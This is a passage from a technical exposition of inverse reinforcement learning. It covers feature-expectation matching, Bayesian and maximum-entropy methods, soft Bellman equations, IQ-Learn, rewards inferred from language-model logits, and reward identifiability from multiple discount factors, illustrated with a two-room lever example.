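The policy's value is then w·μ(π). If the features indicate the states, μ(π) is just the list of discounted visits.

Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the values of the two policies differ by at most

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

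where μ_E denotes the expert's feature expectations. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is correct.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between choosing a reward and computing an optimal policy for it, much like Ng and Russell's third algorithm. In each round, it finds the weights w, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert's value exceeds that of every policy found so far by the largest margin t. If t is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes an optimal policy for these weights and adds it to the list. Finding the weights is the same problem as training a support vector machine to separate the expert's feature expectations from those of the other policies. A simpler version finds the weights by geometric projection instead.

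When the algorithm stops, a person can inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, so the learner chooses the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's.

The agent that tosses a coin in both rooms shows how different this aim is from recovering a reward. When it starts in A, its feature expectations are (5.5, 4.5). Suppose this agent is the expert and the learner's first policy always pulls lever 2, which gives (10, 0). The expert visits B more, so the first guess rewards B, and the best response is always to pull lever 1, which gives (1, 9). The expert's feature expectations are halfway between those of the two policies, so no weights make the expert better than both, and the algorithm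 stops. The learner now tosses a coin once to choose a lever and pulls that lever for ever. Under the reward of 1 in B, this gives 0 or 9 with equal chances, an average of 4.5, the same as the expert. The averages match for every state-only reward, but the learner behaves nothing like the expert and has not found out what the expert wants.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order

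k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1−γ)ε) )

and that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner comes within ε of the expert if it sees at least

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Neither bound depends on the number of states. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid with γ = 0.99, where 30 per cent of moves became random. They divided the grid into 64 regions, gave each region a reward with probability 0.1, and used one feature per region. The algorithm needed only a few trajectories to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than three methods that copied the expert's actions. The theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 per cent of the highest possible value with 95 per cent confidence. The comparison with the copying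 methods somewhat favours the algorithm, because it was given the transition probabilities and was scored by the best policy on its list, which one can identify only by knowing the true reward.

In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives shares of driving time and the weight on collisions for three of the styles.

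| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learner | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced each style recognisably, though in the nasty style it spent more time in the right lane than the driver did. The weights mostly make sense, but the theory guarantees nothing about them. In the last row, the weight slightly rewards collisions, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

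Matching feature expectations can also help when there are several experts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2020) assume that each expert's reward is a random variation on a common reward. They show that matching feature expectations then produces policies that are approximately optimal for the common reward.

### A probability distribution over rewards

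A learner can also keep all the candidate rewards and weight them by plausibility. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over rewards before any observations, and updating it with each observed action. They assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Z

where Q* is the optimal state-action value under R, and α measures the learner's confidence that the expert chooses well. By Bayes' theorem, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is proportional to the prior times the probabilities of all the observed actions.

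The action probabilities in a state add up to 1 only if Z is the sum of exp(αQ*(s,a)) over all actions, so Z depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's printed posterior treats Z as a constant, which favours large rewards even when they don't explain the observed actions. Suppose α = 1 and the learner has seen one pull of lever 1 in each room. With Z held constant, the reward (1, 1) is about 7 times as probable as (−1, 1), relative to the prior, even though an agent with reward (1, 1) wouldn't care which lever it pulled. With the correct Z, (−1, 1) is about 3 times as probable as (1, 1).

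The prior adds information about the reward that the behaviour does not provide. When nothing else is known about the reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax for each state. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution centred on zero if most states are probably neutral, and a distribution with peaks at both ends of the range for tasks with a few goals.

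In the two-room example with a uniform prior and Rmax = 1, the expert almost never errs when α is very large, and the posterior approaches a uniform distribution over the triangle of rewards with R(B) ≥ R(A). The mean of that distribution is (−1/3, 1/3), while the linear program with a small λ returns the corner (−1, 1). Both rewards make the agent prefer B, but the gap between R(B) and R(A) is three times as large in the linear program's solution, entirely because the two methods use different selection rules.

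The posterior mean is also the right reward for planning. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. A policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward. This also holds in a new environment if the posterior is right and the reward keeps the same form.

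Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The prior accounts for the program's penalty, since the logarithm of its density is a constant minus a multiple of Σ|R(s)|. But the program's first term would require a likelihood that grows exponentially with the gap between the two best actions, and Ramachandran and Amir's model uses a different likelihood. In the two rooms, their printed posterior with a weak Laplacian prior is highest at (Rmax, Rmax), which the program can return only if Rmax is zero.

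Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm estimates the posterior mean by taking a random walk through possible rewards and averaging the ones it visits. It stores the optimal policy for the current reward and uses the advantage test to check whether that policy is still optimal at the next one. If it isn't, a few rounds of policy iteration are usually enough to find the new optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states N if the prior is uniform and Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They call this condition harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. However, shrinking the rewards without raising α also makes the expert's choices look more random. Under the conditions of their proof, the observations can change the relative probability of two rewards only by a bounded factor, so the posterior stays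 close to the prior however large the problem is.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One expert was a learning agent stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The test was hard for Ng and Russell's algorithm because it assumes an optimal expert and tends to return rewards of zero or ±Rmax. In a separate test on adventure games, where neighbouring states often have similar rewards, a prior that included this correlation did better than uniform and Gaussian priors.

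The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find Q* for thousands of candidate rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by sampling state-action values and computing the reward from them, which takes a single step of the Bellman equation. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and works in continuous spaces, where it outperformed the previous best method, AVRIL.

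### The average feasible reward

Lazzati and Metelli divide selection rules into three groups by how they handle the remaining uncertainty. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest maximum loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Average-case methods, including the Bayesian one, minimise the average loss. Lazzati and Metelli prefer average-case methods but show that the uniform prior is less neutral than it looks.

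The two rooms illustrate this with state-only rewards. The agent can pull either lever in each room, so there are four deterministic policies. When the reward is drawn uniformly from the square, each room is equally likely to have the higher reward. Going to A and staying there is therefore optimal with probability one half, as is going to B and staying there. The other two policies, alternating between the rooms and staying in the starting room, are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal. That has probability zero, so a learner with this prior rules out both policies before seeing any behaviour.

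Lazzati and Metelli instead choose a bounded set of rewards in which every deterministic policy has a feasible region of the same volume. They let the reward depend on the action, and they limit values and advantages rather than rewards. The average reward in the expert's region, called the *centroid*, then has a simple form, which follows from the explicit formula for feasible rewards in terms of values V(s) and penalties ξ(s,a).

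Suppose the expert visits every state. Within the limits, each V(s) is uniformly distributed between some −C and C, so its average is 0. Each penalty ξ(s,a) for an unused action is uniformly distributed between 0 and some M, so its average is M/2. The average reward is then 0 for the expert's actions and −M/2 for all others. Adding a constant and rescaling turns these into 1 and 0. In states the expert never visits, the estimation algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

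In the two rooms, the centroid is 1 for pulling lever 1 and 0 for pulling lever 2. Up to a constant, this is the earlier reward that only penalises lever 2, and it does not favour being in B. The Bayesian mean of (−1/3, 1/3) is also an average over feasible rewards, but under it the expert's behaviour is due entirely to a preference for B. This is because the Bayesian prior allowed rewards to depend only on the room, whereas the centroid also averages over rewards that depend on the lever.

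The centroid is easy to estimate because the learner only has to record which states the expert visits and what it does there. For example, if the expert visits ten states and the rarest appears in one trajectory out of five, 27 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward, provided the expert acted optimally.

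In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid can move in four directions or stay put. The expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, the four directions are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right. An agent following the optimal policy for the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert visited, even though those actions now lead elsewhere. This policy closely resembles one designed to reproduce the share of time the expert spends in each state-action pair, except that it gives all visited states equal importance.

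## Agents that choose at random: the soft Bellman equations

If the learner assumes that the agent always acts optimally, it can infer which state-action values are larger, but not by how much. This assumption also fits real behaviour badly. Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same recorded situation usually do different things, which a model with one best action per state can't explain. If the agent pulls lever 2 even once, the learner must reject every reward that makes lever 1 strictly better, however well that reward explains the other thousand pulls.

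Both problems become easier if the agent chooses at random but takes better actions more often. Every action then has a positive probability, so a single odd choice cannot rule out a reward. The probabilities also reflect how much the actions differ in value.

### Reward plus entropy

The *entropy* of the agent's choice in state s measures how random it is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, log k, if the agent chooses evenly among k actions. With two levers the maximum is 0.693. Suppose the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + τH(π(·|s)), where the temperature τ is the weight on randomness. Let V(s) be the highest value it can achieve from s, and let

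Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

In state s, the agent has to choose probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σₐ q(a) [Q(s,a) − τ log q(a)]

To solve this, define L(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and p(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − L(s))/τ). The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1. Since Q(s,a) = L(s) + τ log p(a), the quantity to maximise equals

L(s) − τ Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best probabilities are therefore p, and the highest value is L(s):

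V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

These equations, together with the definition of Q, are the *soft Bellman equations*. The log-sum-exponential replaces the maximum in the optimality equation, and lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus τ log k. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that changing every Q by at most d changes V by at most d. The earlier contraction argument therefore still applies, and the equations have exactly one solution.

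In the two rooms, with the original reward and τ = 1, being in B instead of A adds 1 to the reward and changes nothing else. So V(B) = V(A) + 1, and lever 1 is worth 0.9 more than lever 2 in either room. The agent pulls lever 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) = 0.711 and lever 2 with probability 0.289. This gives V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. Of V(A), 6.40 comes from rewards and 6.01 from entropy.

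The agent chooses lever 1 with probability 0.9999 at temperature τ = 0.1, 0.858 at τ = 0.5 and 0.522 at τ = 10. As τ falls to zero, the agent becomes a strict maximiser. Doubling both the reward and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so behaviour can reveal rewards only in units of τ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* sets τ = 1 for this reason.

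The soft agent differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational expert in Bayesian IRL, whose probabilities depend on Q*, the value of acting perfectly from the next step on. The soft agent's Q includes the effect of the agent's own later randomness. Both models give a probability of 0.711 in the two rooms, but in the three-room corridor with rewards (0, 0, 1), the Boltzmann-rational agent moves right from room 1 with probability 0.692 and the soft agent with probability 0.671.

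For a known policy, the soft equations become linear again. The entropy terms are then fixed numbers that one can add to the reward:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman expectation equation with an adjusted reward. Rawat and Rust describe a soft version of policy iteration that alternates between solving this equation and recomputing the choice probabilities.

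### The same equations from taste shocks

Economists derived these equations without using entropy. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent's reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. For example, a superintendent may replace one engine and keep another with the same recorded history because the first was making an odd noise.

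Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and time steps and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has the distribution function exp(−exp(−(x − m)/τ)). Choose m so that the mean is zero. The agent picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that this maximum is at most x is a product over the actions:

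Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x − m − Q(s,a))/τ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/τ) Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ))

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The expected maximum is therefore exactly the soft value V(s).

The probability of choosing a is the derivative of the expected maximum with respect to Q(s,a), because raising Q(s,a) by a tiny amount raises the maximum by the same amount when a is the chosen action and otherwise has no effect. Differentiating the log-sum-exponential gives exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ), as before.

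Some authors use Gumbel shocks with m = 0, whose mean is 0.577τ. Kang shows that this choice adds the same constant to every Q-value and does not change the policy. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1 the constant is 5.19, which can make two correct calculations look inconsistent.

The two models explain randomness differently. In the economists' model, the agent makes the best choice at every step, and its behaviour looks random only because the observer lacks information. The average shock for a chosen action is −τ log π(a|s), or 0.341 for lever 1 and 1.241 for lever 2. It is larger for lever 2 because the agent pulls that lever only when the shocks strongly favour it. The average over the agent's choices is 0.601, which is the entropy. In this model, the 6.01 is reward that the agent receives but the observer doesn't see. In the other model, the agent likes to mix its actions. Rawat and Rust doubt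 that people care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention a third interpretation, in which entropy is the cost of learning about the options, but note that it covers only one-off decisions.

Kang proves that both models give every trajectory the same probability, so records of states and actions can't distinguish between them. The difference matters when someone uses the inferred values to judge whether the agent is better off.

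Both versions also handle duplicate options poorly. Suppose an engineer adds a third lever that does the same thing as lever 2. The model predicts that the agent will go to B with probability 0.552 instead of 0.711, because the duplicate lever has its own independent shock. This is implausible for a person who regards the two levers as the same option. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive and that its great advantage is computational. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no simple formula for the choice probabilities.

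### From choice probabilities to differences in Q

Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities for two actions in the same state and subtracting eliminates V(s):

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = τ log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) )

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced this inversion in 1993. For the soft agent in the two rooms, log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9, so the learner can infer that lever 1 is worth 0.9 more than lever 2. If the agent were a strict maximiser, the learner could infer only that lever 1 is worth at least as much as lever 2.

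The comparison between rooms is still missing, since adding 100 to both state-action values in A would leave all the probabilities the same.

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm tries many candidate rewards and solves the non-linear soft Bellman equation for each one. Hotz and Miller used the inversion to avoid this repeated computation. They estimate the policy from the data first, and with the policy known, the equations are linear. Q then splits into a part from rewards and a part from shocks, each with its own linear system. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the learner needs to solve only K + 1 linear systems.

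Suppose the learner assumes the reward is θ in room B and 0 in room A. Under the observed policy, starting in B instead of A brings exactly one more discounted visit to B, so the reward part of Q is 0.9θ higher for lever 1 than for lever 2. The shock part is the same for both levers because the agent is equally random in both rooms. The observed difference is 0.9, so θ = 1.

The shortcut makes the estimated reward less precise, because it carries over errors from the estimated policy. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira, who use the estimated reward to recompute the policy, estimate the reward again, and repeat. If the repetitions converge, the result is the same as with Rust's method.

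### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe every reward that is compatible with a soft agent's policy. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. There is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is its value function:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

No other reward is possible, because the soft equations require τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives the formula.

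It remains to check that this reward works. Under it, r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) equals v(s) + τ log π(a|s). Putting this into the log-sum-exponential gives

τ log Σₐ exp(v(s)/τ + log π(a|s)) = v(s) + τ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the corresponding choice probabilities are π. Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness with Jensen's inequality rather than the contraction property.

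If two rewards give the same policy, with value functions v₁ and v₂, then subtracting their formulas shows that they differ by potential shaping with potential v₁ − v₂. Shaping also never changes a soft agent's policy, because it adds the same number to every Q in a state. The policy therefore determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state.

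The table shows three of the rewards that fit the soft agent in the two rooms. The last column shows what each reward predicts would happen if someone swapped where the levers lead.

| v(A), v(B) | r(A,1) | r(A,2) | r(B,1) | r(B,2) | Probability of lever 1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.341 | −1.241 | −0.341 | −1.241 | 0.711 |
| 12.41, 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.289 |
| 0, −1 | 0.559 | −1.241 | −0.441 | −2.241 | 0.937 |

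The first reward is log π. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator, since it fits any behaviour perfectly and contains no information beyond the policy. The second is the original reward. An agent with the third reward dislikes B but likes lever 1 enough to keep going there.

Under strict optimality, the learner could choose both a value for each state and a nonnegative penalty ξ(s,a) for each unused action. A soft agent's policy fixes every penalty at −τ log π(a|s), so only the values remain free. In the two-room example, this leaves two free choices instead of four.

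Random choice also lets an observer detect some reward changes that don't affect a strict maximiser's behaviour, such as subtracting 10 from r(A,2). After this change, a soft agent would pull lever 2 in A only about once in 70,000 times. In B, where the rewards have not changed, it would pull lever 1 with probability 0.759 instead of 0.711, because the value of being in A has fallen.

A learner that used the strict model here would mistake randomness for indifference, as with the coin-tossing agent, and would exclude the original reward.

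Cao and colleagues illustrated the remaining ambiguity with a random environment of 10 states and 5 actions. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transition probabilities, and ran it from six random starting points to find a reward and a value function that fit them. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the optimiser already had the exact policy.

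Shaping adds φ(s₀) to the value of every policy that starts in s₀, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the difference between two policies' values from that state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses this to compare policies without identifying the reward, by substituting log π for it. Starting in A, always pulling lever 1 is worth −3.41 under log π and always pulling lever 2 is worth −12.41. The difference is 9, the same as under the original reward, where the values are 9 and 0. The substitution works only in the environment where the learner observed the agent. After the swap, the difference is still 9 under log π but −9 under the original reward.

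### Maximum-entropy IRL

In machine learning, the soft model came from the problem of choosing among the many policies that can match an expert's average feature totals. For example, the apprenticeship learner tossed a coin only once to match an expert that tossed one at every step. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the expert's features, so as to assume nothing about the behaviour beyond what the features require. If one measures entropy step by step, this rule picks the agent that tosses a coin at every step, because no policy is more random.

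For a fixed number of steps and τ = 1, the trajectory form of the model is

P(trajectory) = (1/Z) μ(s₀) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) exp(Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ))

where μ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the transitions are deterministic, a soft agent with no discounting produces exactly these probabilities. When they are random, it does not.

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a soft agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The trajectory formula gives a probability of 0.58. It also wrongly predicts that the gamble succeeds 98 per cent of the time, because it multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, as if the agent could partly choose the outcome.

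Suppose a learner fits the formula to trajectories from a real agent, in an environment where any action can lead to any state. The true probability of a trajectory is μ(s₀) times the product of π(aₜ|sₜ)P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) over all steps. The formula matches this on every trajectory only if exp(r(s,a)) is proportional to π(a|s). With an unrestricted reward, the learner therefore recovers log π plus a constant.

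In the theorem above, this is the case where v is the same in every state. An agent with such a reward gains nothing by looking ahead, since no state is better to reach than any other. Cao and colleagues therefore say that the method implicitly treats the demonstrator as myopic. If an agent pulls a lever because of the state it leads to, the learner will conclude that the agent likes pulling the lever. The recovered reward still reproduces the policy in the original environment, but it may fail in another. Cao and colleagues make this point in general terms in their main text, but their appendix makes clear that it concerns random transitions.

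Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, avoids the problem by measuring the randomness of the agent's choices alone and leaving the transition probabilities as they are. It looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best soft agent:

minimise over r: max_π [ E_π(total reward) + τH(π) ] − E_expert(total reward)

Here H(π) is the total expected entropy of the choices. If some r(s,a) rises slightly, the first term grows in proportion to the soft agent's expected visits to that state-action pair, and the second term grows in proportion to the expert's. If rewards are unrestricted, the minimum therefore occurs where the soft agent and the expert have the same expected visits to every state-action pair.

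*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, solving the min-max problem is the same as choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. Along any trajectory, the sum of −τ log π(a|s) equals the soft agent's optimal value minus the rewards collected, plus terms that measure how much better or worse the transitions turned out than expected. These terms average to zero, but in a finite sample they need not cancel unless the transitions are deterministic, so the two methods can give different answers. The min-max problem is also easier to solve reliably because it is convex, while maximum likelihood over rewards generally isn't.

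### Learning Q instead of the reward

The min-max problem contains a forward problem, because each new reward requires a new soft-optimal policy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove this inner problem by searching over Q instead of r. Any function Q determines a policy through the choice probabilities. It also determines the only reward for which it is the soft-optimal state-action value:

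r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

The learner therefore adjusts a single function, usually a neural network, to maximise

E_expert[ r(s,a) − αr(s,a)² ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

where the first average is over the expert's discounted steps. The first term is the reward the expert receives, less a penalty on large rewards, and the second is what the best soft agent would achieve. This is one of several penalties that Garg and colleagues consider. They prove that the problem is concave in Q, so a search over unrestricted functions can't get stuck at a false maximum. That guarantee doesn't carry over to the weights of a neural network. In practice the learner can use observed next states instead of known transition probabilities.

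Without the penalty, the objective would be ordinary imitation. Over the expert's discounted steps, V(s) − γV(s′) averages to (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], because the later terms cancel. The objective then reduces to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s), the log-probability of the expert's actions. Kang points out that adding any function of the state to Q leaves this part unchanged. IQ-Learn's choice among the shaped rewards therefore depends only on the penalty, which favors small rewards but provides no evidence about the agent.

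In the two rooms, with the soft agent starting in A and a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn returns approximately these rewards:

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| Room B | 0.30 | −0.22 |

The true agent's reward is 1 higher in B than in A and doesn't depend on the lever. The recovered reward instead gives 0.42 for being in B and 0.52 for using lever 1. If someone swapped the levers' destinations, an agent with the recovered reward would pull lever 1 with probability 0.54, while the true agent would pull it with probability 0.29.

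Garg and colleagues nevertheless found a high positive correlation between the learned and true rewards on standard benchmarks, though IQ-Learn's objective doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. IQ-Learn also did well at imitation. It worked with a single expert demonstration in some offline tasks, and on Atari games it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of three to seven with a third of the interaction.

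### Rewards read from language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transitions are known and deterministic, since each chosen token is added to the text, but the reward is not given. The model computes a score called a *logit* for each possible token and turns these scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the soft agent, so it is natural to read the logits as Q.

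Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use this reading to recover a reward for each token. They start from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of demonstration answers. They prove that, with γ = 1, this training is IQ-Learn without the penalty. In the notation used here, the model's log-probabilities then satisfy

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

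where s′ is the text with the new token added. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues again, rearranged for deterministic transitions.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so an agent that maximised their sum would favour short answers. Li and colleagues therefore take each token's log-probability and subtract the log-probability that the same model gave it halfway through fine-tuning. A token gets a high reward if the second half of training made it more likely.

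The paper illustrates the result with a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another 5 hours. The correct answer is $460. The paper compares a correct solution with an altered copy that multiplies the overtime rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2 and reaches $510. In the altered copy, the reward drops at the wrong digit and at the wrong final answer, while most other tokens keep similar rewards.

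Li and colleagues then used the token rewards to train the models further, with the same 100,000 prompts and no new demonstrations. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of instructions. The further training consistently beat fine-tuning alone and matched or beat other methods that learn from demonstrations.

The experiment shows that the token rewards are useful for training, but not that they are the rewards behind the demonstrations. If the writers are soft-optimal and finished texts have no further value, the token rewards of an answer must add up to its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The behaviour therefore determines the differences in total reward between answers to the same prompt, but how each total is divided among the tokens depends on the choice of V. A reward that assigns the whole total to the last token fits the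 model equally well, so the behaviour alone can't establish that the wrong digit itself received the low reward.

Subtracting the earlier model's log-probabilities raises another problem. By the theorem, two different policies can't both be soft-optimal for the same reward in the same environment, so the difference between their log-probabilities is a shaped version of the difference between two rewards, not of the demonstrators' reward.

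Others have derived rewards directly from a language model's logits. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one such result from 2025, the "endogenous reward", which assumes that the training text comes from nearly optimal experts. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that any language model's logits are an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This also holds for a model with random weights, since every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward.

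Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in a text leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective doesn't determine the logits' overall level. That level is the free function v. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that its recovered reward is unique because it has the smallest norm among the rewards that fit. The smallest-norm rule does select one reward, but, like the penalty in IQ-Learn, it is a preference built into the learning method and adds no information about whoever wrote the text.

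## What further evidence identifies the reward

In the two rooms, a *lever reward* of 0 for pulling lever 1 and −0.9 for pulling lever 2 fits the expert's behaviour as well as the original *room reward* of 1 in B and 0 in A, whether the expert is a strict maximiser or a soft agent. But if someone swaps where the levers lead, an agent that starts in A and maximises the lever reward stays there and collects a total room reward of 0, when it could have collected 9 by always pulling lever 2.

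For a soft agent with τ = 1, both rewards belong to a family with one free number, apart from the usual constant. Let d = v(B) − v(A) be the extra value of being in B. The formula that Cao and colleagues proved for soft agents then gives

r(B,a) − r(A,a) = d, for either lever

r(s,1) − r(s,2) = 0.9 − 0.9d, in either room

The lever reward has d = 0 and the room reward has d = 1. The agent's behaviour in the original rooms fits every value of d, so the learner needs some other evidence or assumption to determine d.

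### A second discount factor

Suppose the learner also observes a second soft agent, which has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. This agent pulls lever 1 with probability 0.622, and log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5. If d′ is the difference between its values for the two rooms, its behaviour gives

r(B,a) − r(A,a) = d′

r(s,1) − r(s,2) = 0.5 − 0.5d′

Both agents have the same reward, so d = d′ and 0.9 − 0.9d = 0.5 − 0.5d, which gives d = 1. Therefore the two levers have equal rewards, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and the learner has recovered the room reward up to a constant.

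This works because an agent that pulls lever 1 to reach B prefers that lever less strongly when its discount factor is lower. An agent that likes lever 1 for itself would pull it with probability 0.711 whatever its discount factor.

The conclusion requires the learner to know the second agent's discount factor and temperature. If the discount factor were unknown, d = 2 with a discount factor of 0.7 would also fit. If the temperature were unknown, the lever reward with τ = 1.8 would also produce a probability of 0.622. The comparison would not help with strict maximisers, because they always pull lever 1 under both rewards and both discount factors.

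### The general test for two agents

In general, the two agents may differ in their discount factors, their transition probabilities or both. Setting their formulas for the shared reward equal gives one equation for each state and action:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

The unknowns are the two agents' values, v₁ and v₂. If two solutions exist, the differences between them, w₁ and w₂, satisfy the same equations without the logarithms:

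w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′)

Constant functions always satisfy this equation, with w₁ = c and w₂ = c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂). Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision processes *value-distinguishing* if the equation has no other solutions. The learner can then determine the reward up to a constant.

It is hard to check this definition directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a test on the coefficients of the equations. For the two rooms with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, moving everything to the left gives these coefficients:

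| Room | Lever | w₁(A) | w₁(B) | w₂(A) | w₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

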